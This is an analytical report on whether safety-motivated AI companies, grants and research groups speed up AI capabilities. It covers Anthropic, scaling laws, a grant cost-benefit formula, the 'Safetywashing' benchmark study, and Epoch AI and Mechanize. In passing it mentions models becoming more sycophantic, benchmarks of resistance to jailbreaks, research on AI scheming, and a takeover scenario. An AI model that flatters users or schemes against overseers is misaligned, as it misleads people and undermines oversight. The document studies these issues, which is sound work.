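Some Anthropic employees have said that the company had been trying to hold back but never explicitly committed to doing so. Even a harsh critic concedes that none of its releases up to late 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art. Critics reply that even an accidental misunderstanding would be serious, because Anthropic was raising a great deal of money from people who cared whether it held back. Their explanations for the misunderstanding range from listeners hearing what they wanted to hear to Amodei choosing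 words that would reassure them without committing him.

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, because it consists of recollections of private conversations. Moskovitz and Branwen independently understood much the same thing, so it is unlikely that both misheard. The early releases also suggest that Anthropic did hold back for a while. If so, it later changed course, and critics can fairly complain that it never clearly announced the change.

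Critics have also questioned what Anthropic would do if alignment turned out to be hard. *Core Views* said the company should act as though alignment might be hard until it had good evidence otherwise, and that in the worst case its role would be to "sound the alarm". In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology, and critics concluded that Anthropic would never sound the alarm. His calls for a slowdown in 2026, and Anthropic's delay of its next training run, have since weakened that criticism.

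### How these companies sped up the field

AI companies founded or funded in the name of safety most clearly advanced capabilities by showing that an approach worked. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout when Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI, and programs that played video games didn't impress him. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions. That persuaded him enough for Microsoft to go ahead and invest $1 billion. Amodei's team had scaled up this line of models partly for alignment research, and the models helped OpenAI get the money for GPT-3.

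In January 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders published the "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Any rival could use them to estimate what a bigger model would gain. After GPT-3 came out, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta asked for the resources to build something similar. DeepMind's leaders agreed to commit more resources, but Google's and Meta's held back until ChatGPT became popular.

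Each company has also given others a competitor to race against. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI. ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red" and merge its two AI laboratories. There is less evidence that Anthropic set off a race in its early years. It held back Claude in the summer of 2022, which may have delayed the rush that followed ChatGPT by up to six months, but no longer, because OpenAI released a chatbot anyway.

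The evidence on money and talent is mixed. Investors known for worrying about AI supplied much of Anthropic's early funding, when it had no product and few others would have valued it so highly. Amazon has since invested far more, $8 billion, but might have had nothing to invest in without them. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has recommended jobs at Anthropic to people who want to reduce AI risk. Carlsmith worries that so many AI safety researchers work there that the field has become over-exposed to a single point of failure. Some of them would never have joined an ordinary AI company and others would have built models somewhere else, but nobody has counted how many are in each group.

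### Whether similar companies would have arisen anyway

Some people think someone was bound to build a system like ChatGPT, and that the concern for safety among OpenAI's founders mainly affected what kind of company did it first. They can point out that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017, that Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT, and that chips were getting cheaper every year.

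In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. Christiano wrote that good enough policies like these could dramatically reduce the risk. Anthropic also gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

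Critics object that the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implies that scaling can be responsible. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. Critics also object that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has chosen directors known mainly for building successful technology companies, and that Anthropic lobbied in 2024 to weaken enforcement in a California AI safety bill.

The best argument on the other side is that others were reluctant to commit such large resources to AI. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of its use. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many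 people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Google's reluctance is good evidence that it would not have released a chatbot in 2020 or 2021, but it doesn't show that nobody would have released one by 2024 or 2025. A model like GPT-3 became cheaper to train every year, so more companies could have afforded to try. Releasing a chatbot earlier also doesn't bring powerful AI forward by the same amount of time if hardware later becomes the limit.

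Assume, as before, that each year of preparation removes about 5% of the remaining risk. If safety-minded founders bring powerful AI forward by three years, they must cut the risk by about 14% in other ways to make up for the lost preparation. If the speed-up shrinks to six months by the time powerful AI arrives, they need to cut it by only 2.5%.

Christiano thinks critics overlook that early scaling reduced the hardware overhang. He guesses that this benefit outweighed that of all the additional safety research a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that OpenAI increased the supply of chips as well as using existing ones. Its demand led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, and Altman later sought money in the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories.

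The answer also depends on which decision we suppose had not been made. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI would probably have done much the same with slightly different funding. Without Anthropic, GPT-3 would still have existed and ChatGPT would probably still have started the rush. The decision to train GPT-3 at such a large scale seems to have mattered more. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot, and Amodei wanted to use 10,000 at once. Hao reports that some of his colleagues at OpenAI argued for scaling up more gradually.

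## Judging whether a project helps safety more than it speeds capabilities

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it gave no estimate of how much sooner powerful AI might arrive as a result. A funder can attempt such an estimate before making a grant. It will be rough, but working it out shows what the decision depends on.

### The sum for one grant

The net fall in existential risk from a project is

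*S* − (*D* × *u* × *h*).

*S* is how much the project's safety result reduces risk. *D* is how many days sooner the project would bring powerful AI if nobody else did the same work. *u* is the share of that acceleration that others would not have caused anyway, and *h* is the risk added by each day of acceleration.

In the earlier illustration, powerful AI is five years away and a year's acceleration adds 1.9 percentage points of risk. Each day adds about 0.005 points, so a project that hastens AI by 10 days adds about 0.05 points. If others would have done 80% of it anyway, the project adds only about 0.01 points. The safety result has to lower the risk by more than that.

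*S* needs the same correction for what others would have done. Suppose the safety result is worth 0.03 points if nobody else would have produced it. If others would have caused 80% of the acceleration but none of the safety gain, the project lowers the risk by about 0.02 points. If they would have produced 80% of both, the safety gain shrinks to 0.006 points and the project does slightly more harm than good. The argument that someone else would have done the work therefore supports the project only if it applies more to the acceleration than to the safety gain.

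The next table starts from the 0.01-point case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Risk added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Days of acceleration | 1 to 100 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Share that others would not have caused | 5% to 100% | 0.003 to 0.05 |
| Risk added by a year's acceleration | 0.5 to 5 points | 0.003 to 0.03 |

These ranges are not extreme. Christiano thinks his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, while one guess is that the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by 16 weeks. Both estimates were made afterward, and a funder has to guess in advance.

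The safety gain is the least certain input. Researchers can measure a 58% drop in hallucinations, but nobody knows how to convert that into a change in the chance of extinction.

People who disagree about the size of the extinction risk can still discuss whether a project breaks even, by comparing its contribution with everybody's preparation. In the illustration, that preparation achieves the 1.9 points in a year. A project that causes two days of acceleration after allowing for others (10 days × 20%) therefore breaks even if it contributes as much as everybody's preparation does in two days. If all that preparation came from 1,000 equally good projects a year, each would contribute about nine hours' worth, so this project would have to be five or six times as good as the average to break even.

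Funders also have to allow for their own optimism. If a hundred proposals had no net effect and the errors in the estimates were random, about fifty would look beneficial. In practice, the errors probably lean toward optimism, because the person who knows most about a proposal is usually the one asking for money.

### Hendrycks's rule

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety goal and general capabilities, using standard capability tests such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. They say a method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that more cautious researchers should choose work that has almost no side effects on capabilities. This test doesn't require estimates of days gained or lost, or of extinction risk.

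Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more accurate model. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead want methods that improve anomaly detection while leaving accuracy about the same, and some methods do this.

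Hendrycks and Mazeika would divide up goals that mix safety with capabilities. A truthful model, for example, must have accurate beliefs, hold them with suitable confidence and report them honestly. Companies already work on accuracy, so safety researchers should concentrate on confidence and honesty. Training a model to produce the summaries or code people prefer also makes it more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about lasting human values instead.

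The strict version excludes some of the most useful safety methods, including RLHF and much of what researchers have built on it. It can also reject the project that would do the most good by Christiano's way of scoring. Ranking projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities has the same fault, because a project with a tiny safety benefit and no effect on capabilities would outrank every project that advances them.

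Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require more capable models, and that other researchers will improve capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can use their results. This is persuasive when a funder has good projects of both kinds and can't afford them all. But if others are improving capabilities, they would also have produced most of the capability gains that a safety project adds, so the project does less harm. The argument therefore supports preferring projects that don't advance capabilities more than it supports banning the rest.

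The test also misses some of the harm. A method can speed up AI without changing any benchmark score, by making models easier to sell. It can also make a developer confident enough to release a system that is still dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge the danger of false confidence, but think it matters less while many companies lack a serious safety effort. They wrote that in 2022, and the leading companies now have large safety teams.

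### Safety benchmarks that measure capabilities

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika helped test how often safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. The resulting paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), defines the term as presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each model a single capabilities score. They took 12 tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, put the results on the same scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

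They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. They scored the safety benchmarks so that a higher result meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

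| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
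| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested largely tracked capabilities. Some safety properties got worse as models became more capable. For example, the models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

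Small differences in how researchers measure a property can matter a great deal. One common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model is right with frequency *a* and always states confidence *c*, its score is

(*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Suppose a strong model is right 95% of the time but reports only 85% confidence, while a weak model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. The weak model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, yet its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the strong model's score of about 0.06. The second term of the score is lower for the strong model because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

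They conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety research is distinct from capabilities research, and that new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capabilities. They add that companies can benefit from confusing the two by advertising a more capable model as a safer one, and researchers can benefit by describing capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders.

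### What a correlation can tell a funder

A high correlation between safety scores and general ability doesn't show that work on a safety benchmark speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues compared different models and found that the more capable ones scored higher. They didn't improve one model's safety score and check whether its general ability rose too. A researcher could train a model to avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA's 817 questions without making it any better at maths.

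A project can speed capabilities even if the safety property it improves has a low correlation with them. Resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation with capabilities, but a bank might refuse to buy a model that lacked it. Research that improved this resistance would then raise the developer's revenue, which could hasten the next model.

The correlations are more useful for estimating *S*, the safety gain. If a property improves whenever companies build bigger models, a grant to improve it mostly pays for progress that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. By their figures, this favours work on sycophancy over work on common misconceptions.

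Even this inference can fail, because a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Ren and some of his co-authors concede in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post about the study, that a highly correlated benchmark might fail to capture the safety property, or how it could diverge from capabilities. A model that correctly answers questions about misconceptions might still lie when it has something to gain. There is a similar problem with GPQA and QuALITY, whose questions researchers use in experiments on how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Stronger models answer more of these questions correctly, but that is little evidence about whether the supervision works.

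A reader of the post, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the paper also relies on a benchmark's "slope" without defining it in its methods. This matters because a rank correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If scores rise only from 60 to 62 between the weakest model and the strongest, the correlation can be 100%, even though making a model more capable barely improves its score. A safety method that raised the score to 80 would then be a real advance.

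The figures also describe models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed their training methods a great deal. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as new methods come into use. A funder today could reuse their procedure but shouldn't rely on their numbers.

### What funders ask of applicants

Some recent calls for proposals apply part of this reasoning. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Its guide to the 21 research areas (Open Philanthropy, 2025) tells applicants studying bad behaviour in AI to look for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not where it misunderstands or makes a mistake. Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to disappear as models became more capable.

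In one area covered by the guide, Open Philanthropy wanted methods for training models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, where people can check it. Under a condition called "Beyond the commercial frontier", it asked applicants to go further than companies already had reason to. This helps ensure that the safety gain is one companies would not have produced anyway. It does less to limit acceleration, because Open Philanthropy also wanted models that become much stronger when they reason at length, as measured partly by benchmark performance. A successful project could easily produce a more capable kind of model.

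Other criteria in the guide concern whether a safety method might make models less capable. Applicants who propose more transparent kinds of model get credit for analysing how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with them. Open Philanthropy also prefers new approaches to superintelligence that could compete with today's models on computing efficiency. These preferences are sensible because companies are unlikely to adopt a method that makes their models much worse. But they also favour methods that companies could use to build stronger models.

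In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had seriously considered whether the projects might speed up capabilities, for instance by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. It judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive, because the planned spending was modest ($8 million to $10 million), the projects would not make fundamental improvements to models, and the tools should make AI more transparent and truthful. It also tried to define the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

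The modest budget is the weakest of these reasons. A small programme causes less acceleration than a large one, but it also does less for safety, so we can't tell from its size which effect is greater. The limits on scope are more useful because they can change the balance between the two.

The case also differs between the programme's two halves, forecasting accuracy and sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving noted that AI forecasts become more accurate as training uses more computing power, and thought frontier models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without any special training. If so, grants for accuracy alone would only speed up progress that would happen anyway. For sound reasoning, the funder wanted to support improvements that companies might not make by default. It expected companies to remove glaring factual errors but to have less reason to remove sycophancy, which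 users often like. That fits the negative correlation in *Safetywashing*.

Coefficient Giving weighed acceleration when it designed the programme, but told applicants that it would judge them mainly on whether their project was likely to succeed and how much it would improve important decisions. Applicants have an obvious reason to give a low estimate of how much their project would speed capabilities, so there is some sense in not leaving that question to them. But they usually know more than the funder about who else is close to the same result. A funder could ask them which other teams are working on the method, which companies would pay for it, and how it changes a model's scores on general benchmarks, all of which the funder can check.

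## Epoch AI and Mechanize

Even a funder who carefully estimates a project's side effects may not foresee what its staff will do next. In April 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that depended heavily on AI safety funding, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Some people who were worried about AI called this a betrayal, while others thought nobody had broken a promise.

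### Epoch's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI began in 2022 by collecting data on how AI models were growing. Later it also forecast AI progress, tested new models and tracked the hardware behind them. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla says the group exists to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, because better-informed people should make better decisions on average.

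Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been Epoch's largest donor. One commenter put its support at about $9 million, which matches the total of the first three grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1.96 million | General support |
| February 2023 | $0.19 million | Research on differing views about AI |
| April 2023 | $6.92 million | General support |
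| April 2024 | $4.13 million | General support |
| March 2025 | $0.07 million | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8.50 million | General support |
| March 2026 | $2.74 million | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $0.60 million | Computing power |
| October 2026 | $22.73 million | General support |

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates the $4.13 million grant to February 2025 instead. Whichever date is right, Open Philanthropy had granted about $13.3 million before April 2025, so the commenter's figure was too low by the time Mechanize launched.

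OpenAI also paid Epoch to build FrontierMath, a test of expert-level maths problems. Epoch revealed the funding on 20 December 2024, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), and some people accused it of impropriety. Sevilla later admitted that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked about the funding. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, which he said had reduced confidence in its models' scores. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give all AI companies equal access, and tell contributors and the public who was paying.

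### How a test can speed up AI

A benchmark helps developers improve a model by showing them which changes work. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a training method, and all ten models score about 98% on a school maths test, so the company can't tell which version is best. On a harder test, the models might score anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the company can keep the version that did best. A well-known benchmark also gives companies a public score to compete on.

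Tasks that a program can grade can also be used to train models. A training environment consists of a simulated workplace, a task and a grader. For example, a model might get a copy of a firm's accounting software and have to find every invoice the firm has paid twice, and the grader would check its answer. In Mechanize's environments, the grade is the reward the model learns from, according to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle.

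In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so if two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

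Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks that their latest models get right only some of the time. *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales page from the large data supplier Scale, advertises tasks chosen because the best models still fail at them. Some come with automatic graders and are ready for training or testing.

FrontierMath was probably more useful to OpenAI as a target than as training material, because it has only a few hundred problems. OpenAI wanted the test enough to pay for it, but could have commissioned something similar from other mathematicians, so Epoch's decision to build it may have made little difference.

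Sevilla accepts that many of Epoch's projects "may help advance the state of the art", including its research on scaling laws and on what might stop AI from scaling up. The same research has helped people who fear fast AI. Sevilla has pointed out that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an early AI takeover, relies heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with the scenario.

### What Mechanize has done so far

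Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reports that he, Erdil and Barnett planned to sell environments, benchmarks and training data, and that they described their potential market as the roughly $60 trillion the world's workers earn each year. Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected to stay for about another month. Sevilla says that four employees in all left Epoch for Mechanize.

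The company started with software engineering. Mechanize's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* says that it sells its environments "to the leading AI labs". Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that by August 2026 Mechanize had about 35 staff and Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its own coding AI. According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), Google wanted to hire some of the staff and license the technology without exclusive rights. Investors had valued the whole company at $500 million earlier that year.

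Google has since completed the deal, and Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The founders bet that AI would spread through the whole economy, but so far they have mainly served frontier AI companies.

Google's interest is good evidence that Mechanize's technology or staff can help make better coding models, but it doesn't show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, only one of them trained on Mechanize's environments, and Mechanize doesn't seem to have published such a test. Another start-up, Reific, reports that training on its environments raised an open model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this. Reific's result also isn't evidence of the quality of Mechanize's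 work.

Other companies would also have supplied many of the same environments. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Sacra's *Fleet* estimates that the annualised revenue of another rival, Fleet, grew from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026. With this much competition, losing one supplier would probably have delayed the frontier companies very little.

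Mechanize may still have had some effect through Google, which was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Helping Google catch up doesn't advance the frontier directly, but it could make the leaders less willing to slow down.

### Whether the founders were mistaken

The simplest complaint is that Mechanize's founders are wrong about AI and their company is therefore dangerous. If so, the company would be just as dangerous had they never worked at Epoch or received any AI safety funding.

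To support this complaint, critics need evidence that Mechanize speeds up AI at least somewhat, and that the added risk outweighs the benefit of getting AI sooner. In the earlier illustration, with powerful AI five years away, each day of acceleration adds roughly 400,000 expected deaths among people alive now, while getting AI a day earlier would save at most about 160,000 lives, even if AI ended all deaths. With powerful AI 30 years away, a day's acceleration adds only about 120,000 expected deaths, so someone who counts only people alive now could favour speed.

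Better evidence on timelines and the value of preparation could show that the founders were mistaken, but not that they wronged anybody.

### Whether anyone broke an understanding

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement, "You are a traitor." That is a different charge, because it assumes he owed somebody loyalty. Critics could support it with a grant agreement, an application or a private message in which Epoch or the founders promised to reduce AI risk, or at least not to speed AI up.

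The public record contains little about what Epoch promised. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists the first grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which shows why the funder was interested but not what Epoch agreed to do. Open Philanthropy said the $6.9 million grant was for research on trends in machine learning, to help people understand the pace of progress and forecast advanced AI, and Epoch did that research.

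Critics can point instead to an implied understanding that Epoch's purpose was to reduce existential risk. Epoch raised money and advertised jobs, without a disclaimer, on an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk. Several people had assumed that reducing this risk was its purpose, and were surprised to learn otherwise after Mechanize's launch. Defenders answer that Epoch never called itself a safety organisation and that the founders had been open about their views. Barnett, for example, had argued publicly against the usual case for AI risk for years. His openness is a good defence against the charge of deception, although a donor could have read Epoch's reports without seeing his posts.

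Sevilla says that his views are not Epoch's. He says the staff hold a range of views, which he thinks helps them work out what will happen. He co-founded Epoch partly to get more evidence about AI risk, and he became more sceptical as he learned more. He says he tried to be transparent about this, but he changed his mind often and explaining every change took time.

Donors may therefore have given money to people whose views changed before they spent it. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, and by January 2025 Sevilla was publicly calling it a mistake to slow AI down. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views have changed like this should offer to return its unspent money. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would then owe its donors refunds for deciding to concentrate on AI. The case for refunds is weak if Epoch's donors were paying for data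 and forecasts, but stronger if they were paying for a commitment to reduce risk. Sevilla's statements to donors in 2022 and 2023 would help settle what they were paying for.

Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's co-founders, left to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether AI schemes against people. If leaving Epoch to act on one's own beliefs is a betrayal, then he committed one too. Critics can reply that everyone expected Epoch's staff to reduce AI risk, so only founding Mechanize went against expectations. But they need evidence that the staff knew about and accepted this expectation.

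Some people think that anyone who benefits from safety money has a duty not to do what most informed people in the field consider harmful, even if they never promised not to. A strict version of this duty would make it hard to fund independent research on AI risk, because a researcher who concluded from the evidence that the field was wrong would still have to act as if it were right.

Another, narrower question is whether Mechanize used anything that belonged to Epoch. One critic wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. Sevilla says Epoch may negotiate a fair price with former staff who want to make money from work they did there. Mechanize is not on Epoch's list of clients and partners, but the list can omit engagements worth less than $30,000. A licence agreement, or a statement that Mechanize took nothing, would answer the question.

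The best-documented grievance against Epoch is about FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote problems for it without knowing that OpenAI was paying, and some might have refused if they had known. Epoch has admitted that not telling them was a mistake, but this happened before Mechanize existed and doesn't show that it was wrong for Epoch staff to leave and found a company.

### Whether the funders failed to ask

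Some commenters hold donors partly responsible. Open Philanthropy could have asked Epoch's leaders whether they wanted AI to arrive sooner, which companies would use their research, and what staff might do with their expertise if they left. Anyone who claims it didn't ask would need evidence from its internal notes on the grants or from somebody involved.

Open Philanthropy's public description of the $6.9 million grant is three sentences and doesn't mention possible effects on capabilities. That is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't consider them, because funders usually ask about more than they publish. It may have learned that opinions at Epoch differed and decided the data was worth paying for anyway.

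Its later grants fit this explanation. In March 2025, after the argument over OpenAI's money, it paid for improvements to FrontierMath, including a contest to see how well human mathematicians did on the problems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. In 2026 Coefficient Giving granted Epoch another $26.1 million, more than in all the earlier years combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, gave $646,000 that year. Funders would be very unlikely to keep supporting Epoch if they thought it had deceived them, but their support doesn't prove that the early grants were wise.

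Epoch has become more explicit about what donors are paying for. On its website, it now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and says that its projects may advance AI or slow it down. Sevilla adds in his essay that Epoch isn't meant to be an incubator for companies but is happy to employ people with different beliefs and to part ways with them later. His new rules cover who owns and pays for benchmarks but don't restrict what former staff may do.

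OpenAI remains a client, and in 2026 it worked with Epoch on an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, so it may profit when AI advances quickly. Epoch argues that this would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. Donors can now read all of this before they give, which they couldn't in 2022.

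## Choosing staff and grantees without creating an echo chamber

After three of Epoch's staff founded Mechanize, some people who worry about AI asked whether Epoch should have hired them. If a research group employs only people who fear AI, its staff are less likely to leave and start a company like Mechanize. But the group's forecasts may be worse, and its staff may not notice.

### Three policies from one argument

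Chris Leong started the argument on 18 April 2025 in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a thread of his short comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted organisations to be more careful about whom they hire to forecast AI progress or test models. He thought it short-sighted to consider only how well someone will do the job, because a job also gives people skills and standing that they keep when they leave. He added that forecasters need colleagues with varied views and frank conversations with outsiders. Both become harder if staff might use what they learn to speed AI up.

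Yarrow Bouchard told Leong that these aims conflict. Bouchard argued that Epoch must either accept that its staff will have their own ideas of what is ethical, which may include founding a company to automate labour, or hire only people who expect AGI soon and think it very dangerous, and so bias its forecasts towards those conclusions. David Mathers replied that people can expect AGI late, or have no idea when it will come, and still oppose speeding it up. He thinks even a risk of about 1 in 1,000 is very bad. But he agreed that Bouchard had found "a real tension". He wrote that people who have seen safety projects advance capabilities can reasonably worry about it happening again, and weigh that worry against the risk of an echo chamber.

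Leong then suggested a compromise, in an answer that ChatGPT wrote and he said he fully endorsed. Staff could hold any view about timelines or risk, as long as they agreed on what conduct would betray the organisation's mission, such as leaving to found a company that speeds up AI.

An employer or funder can select people for their shared beliefs about risk, select them for competence alone, or allow any belief but require everyone to follow the same standards of conduct.

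The best argument for selecting on beliefs is that nobody can supervise people after they leave. Someone who thinks acceleration might kill everyone doesn't need a contract to stay away from it. Mathers's reply also makes this policy less narrow than Bouchard feared, since staff could still disagree about dates. But they couldn't disagree about whether acceleration is bad, which is one of the questions their research is supposed to help people answer.

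Selecting on competence alone gives an organisation the widest choice of good forecasters. Applicants have no reason to fake their opinions, and readers who don't share the funder's fears have better grounds to trust the results. But a funder who wants to reduce existential risk is then also paying to train people who may increase it.

ChatGPT's answer gave journalists as an example of shared conduct, since they disagree about politics but all refuse bribes from the people they cover. A reply continuing Bouchard's argument objected that a weak norm wouldn't stop anyone from founding a start-up, while a strong one would put off the non-conformists the policy was meant to attract. Somebody who thinks faster AI will save millions of lives would see a promise never to speed it up as a promise to let people die. ChatGPT's answer conceded that those willing to accept such rules might mostly be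 people who were already worried.

This objection applies much less to rules that don't mention acceleration. An optimist could easily agree to tell the director before negotiating with an AI company, or to leave unpublished data behind.

A person's character may also matter more than their beliefs. Leong would be willing to empower someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if their views were the opposite of his. Another commenter, Jason, guessed that a person's strong attraction to money was a better warning sign than their philosophy. But interviewers find character hard to judge, and they are likely to see good sense in people who agree with them.

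### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an echo chamber from what he calls an epistemic bubble. People in a bubble don't hear some relevant views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust anyone who holds those views. By his definition, an echo chamber has three features:

- members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders;
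- the group creates this difference by discrediting outsiders and building up its own members;
- people must accept certain core beliefs to belong, including beliefs that justify the distrust.

Hearing the missing views can be enough to get people out of an epistemic bubble, but it may not help in an echo chamber, where members already expect outsiders to be biased or corrupt and take their disagreement as confirmation of that.

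By this definition, a safety organisation that hires only opponents of acceleration isn't yet an echo chamber, because its staff might still read their critics with an open mind. It becomes one if they learn to assume that anyone who wants faster AI is greedy or foolish.

Both attitudes appear on the forum. When Matthew Barnett defended Mechanize there, readers voted his comment below zero. Leong disagreed with Barnett but asked them to stop downvoting it because he thought the defence deserved to be heard. In the same conversation, Leong wrote that the main reason for the founders not to wait was the chance to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, who also doubted that Mechanize was the best way to do good, called this a clear strawman because Barnett had given other reasons. Leong admitted he had no way of knowing whether money had affected the decision.

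### How insular AI safety is

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the AI magazine Transformer, is the fullest account of the field's insularity. It reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's willingness to criticise the arrangement more impressive but is also an example of how concentrated the money is.

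AI safety organizations, their funders and AI companies also share staff and personal ties. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and the frontier companies whose models it evaluates. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Hiring through these ties can keep outsiders out even if nobody dislikes them. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

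Much of the field's research also avoids outside review. Researchers often publish on their own forums because conferences take months, and those who expect AGI within a few years don't want to wait. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues. One answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers has warned that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming in AI. The group says these authors may over-interpret what they see, as some researchers did when they tried to teach apes language 50 years ago.

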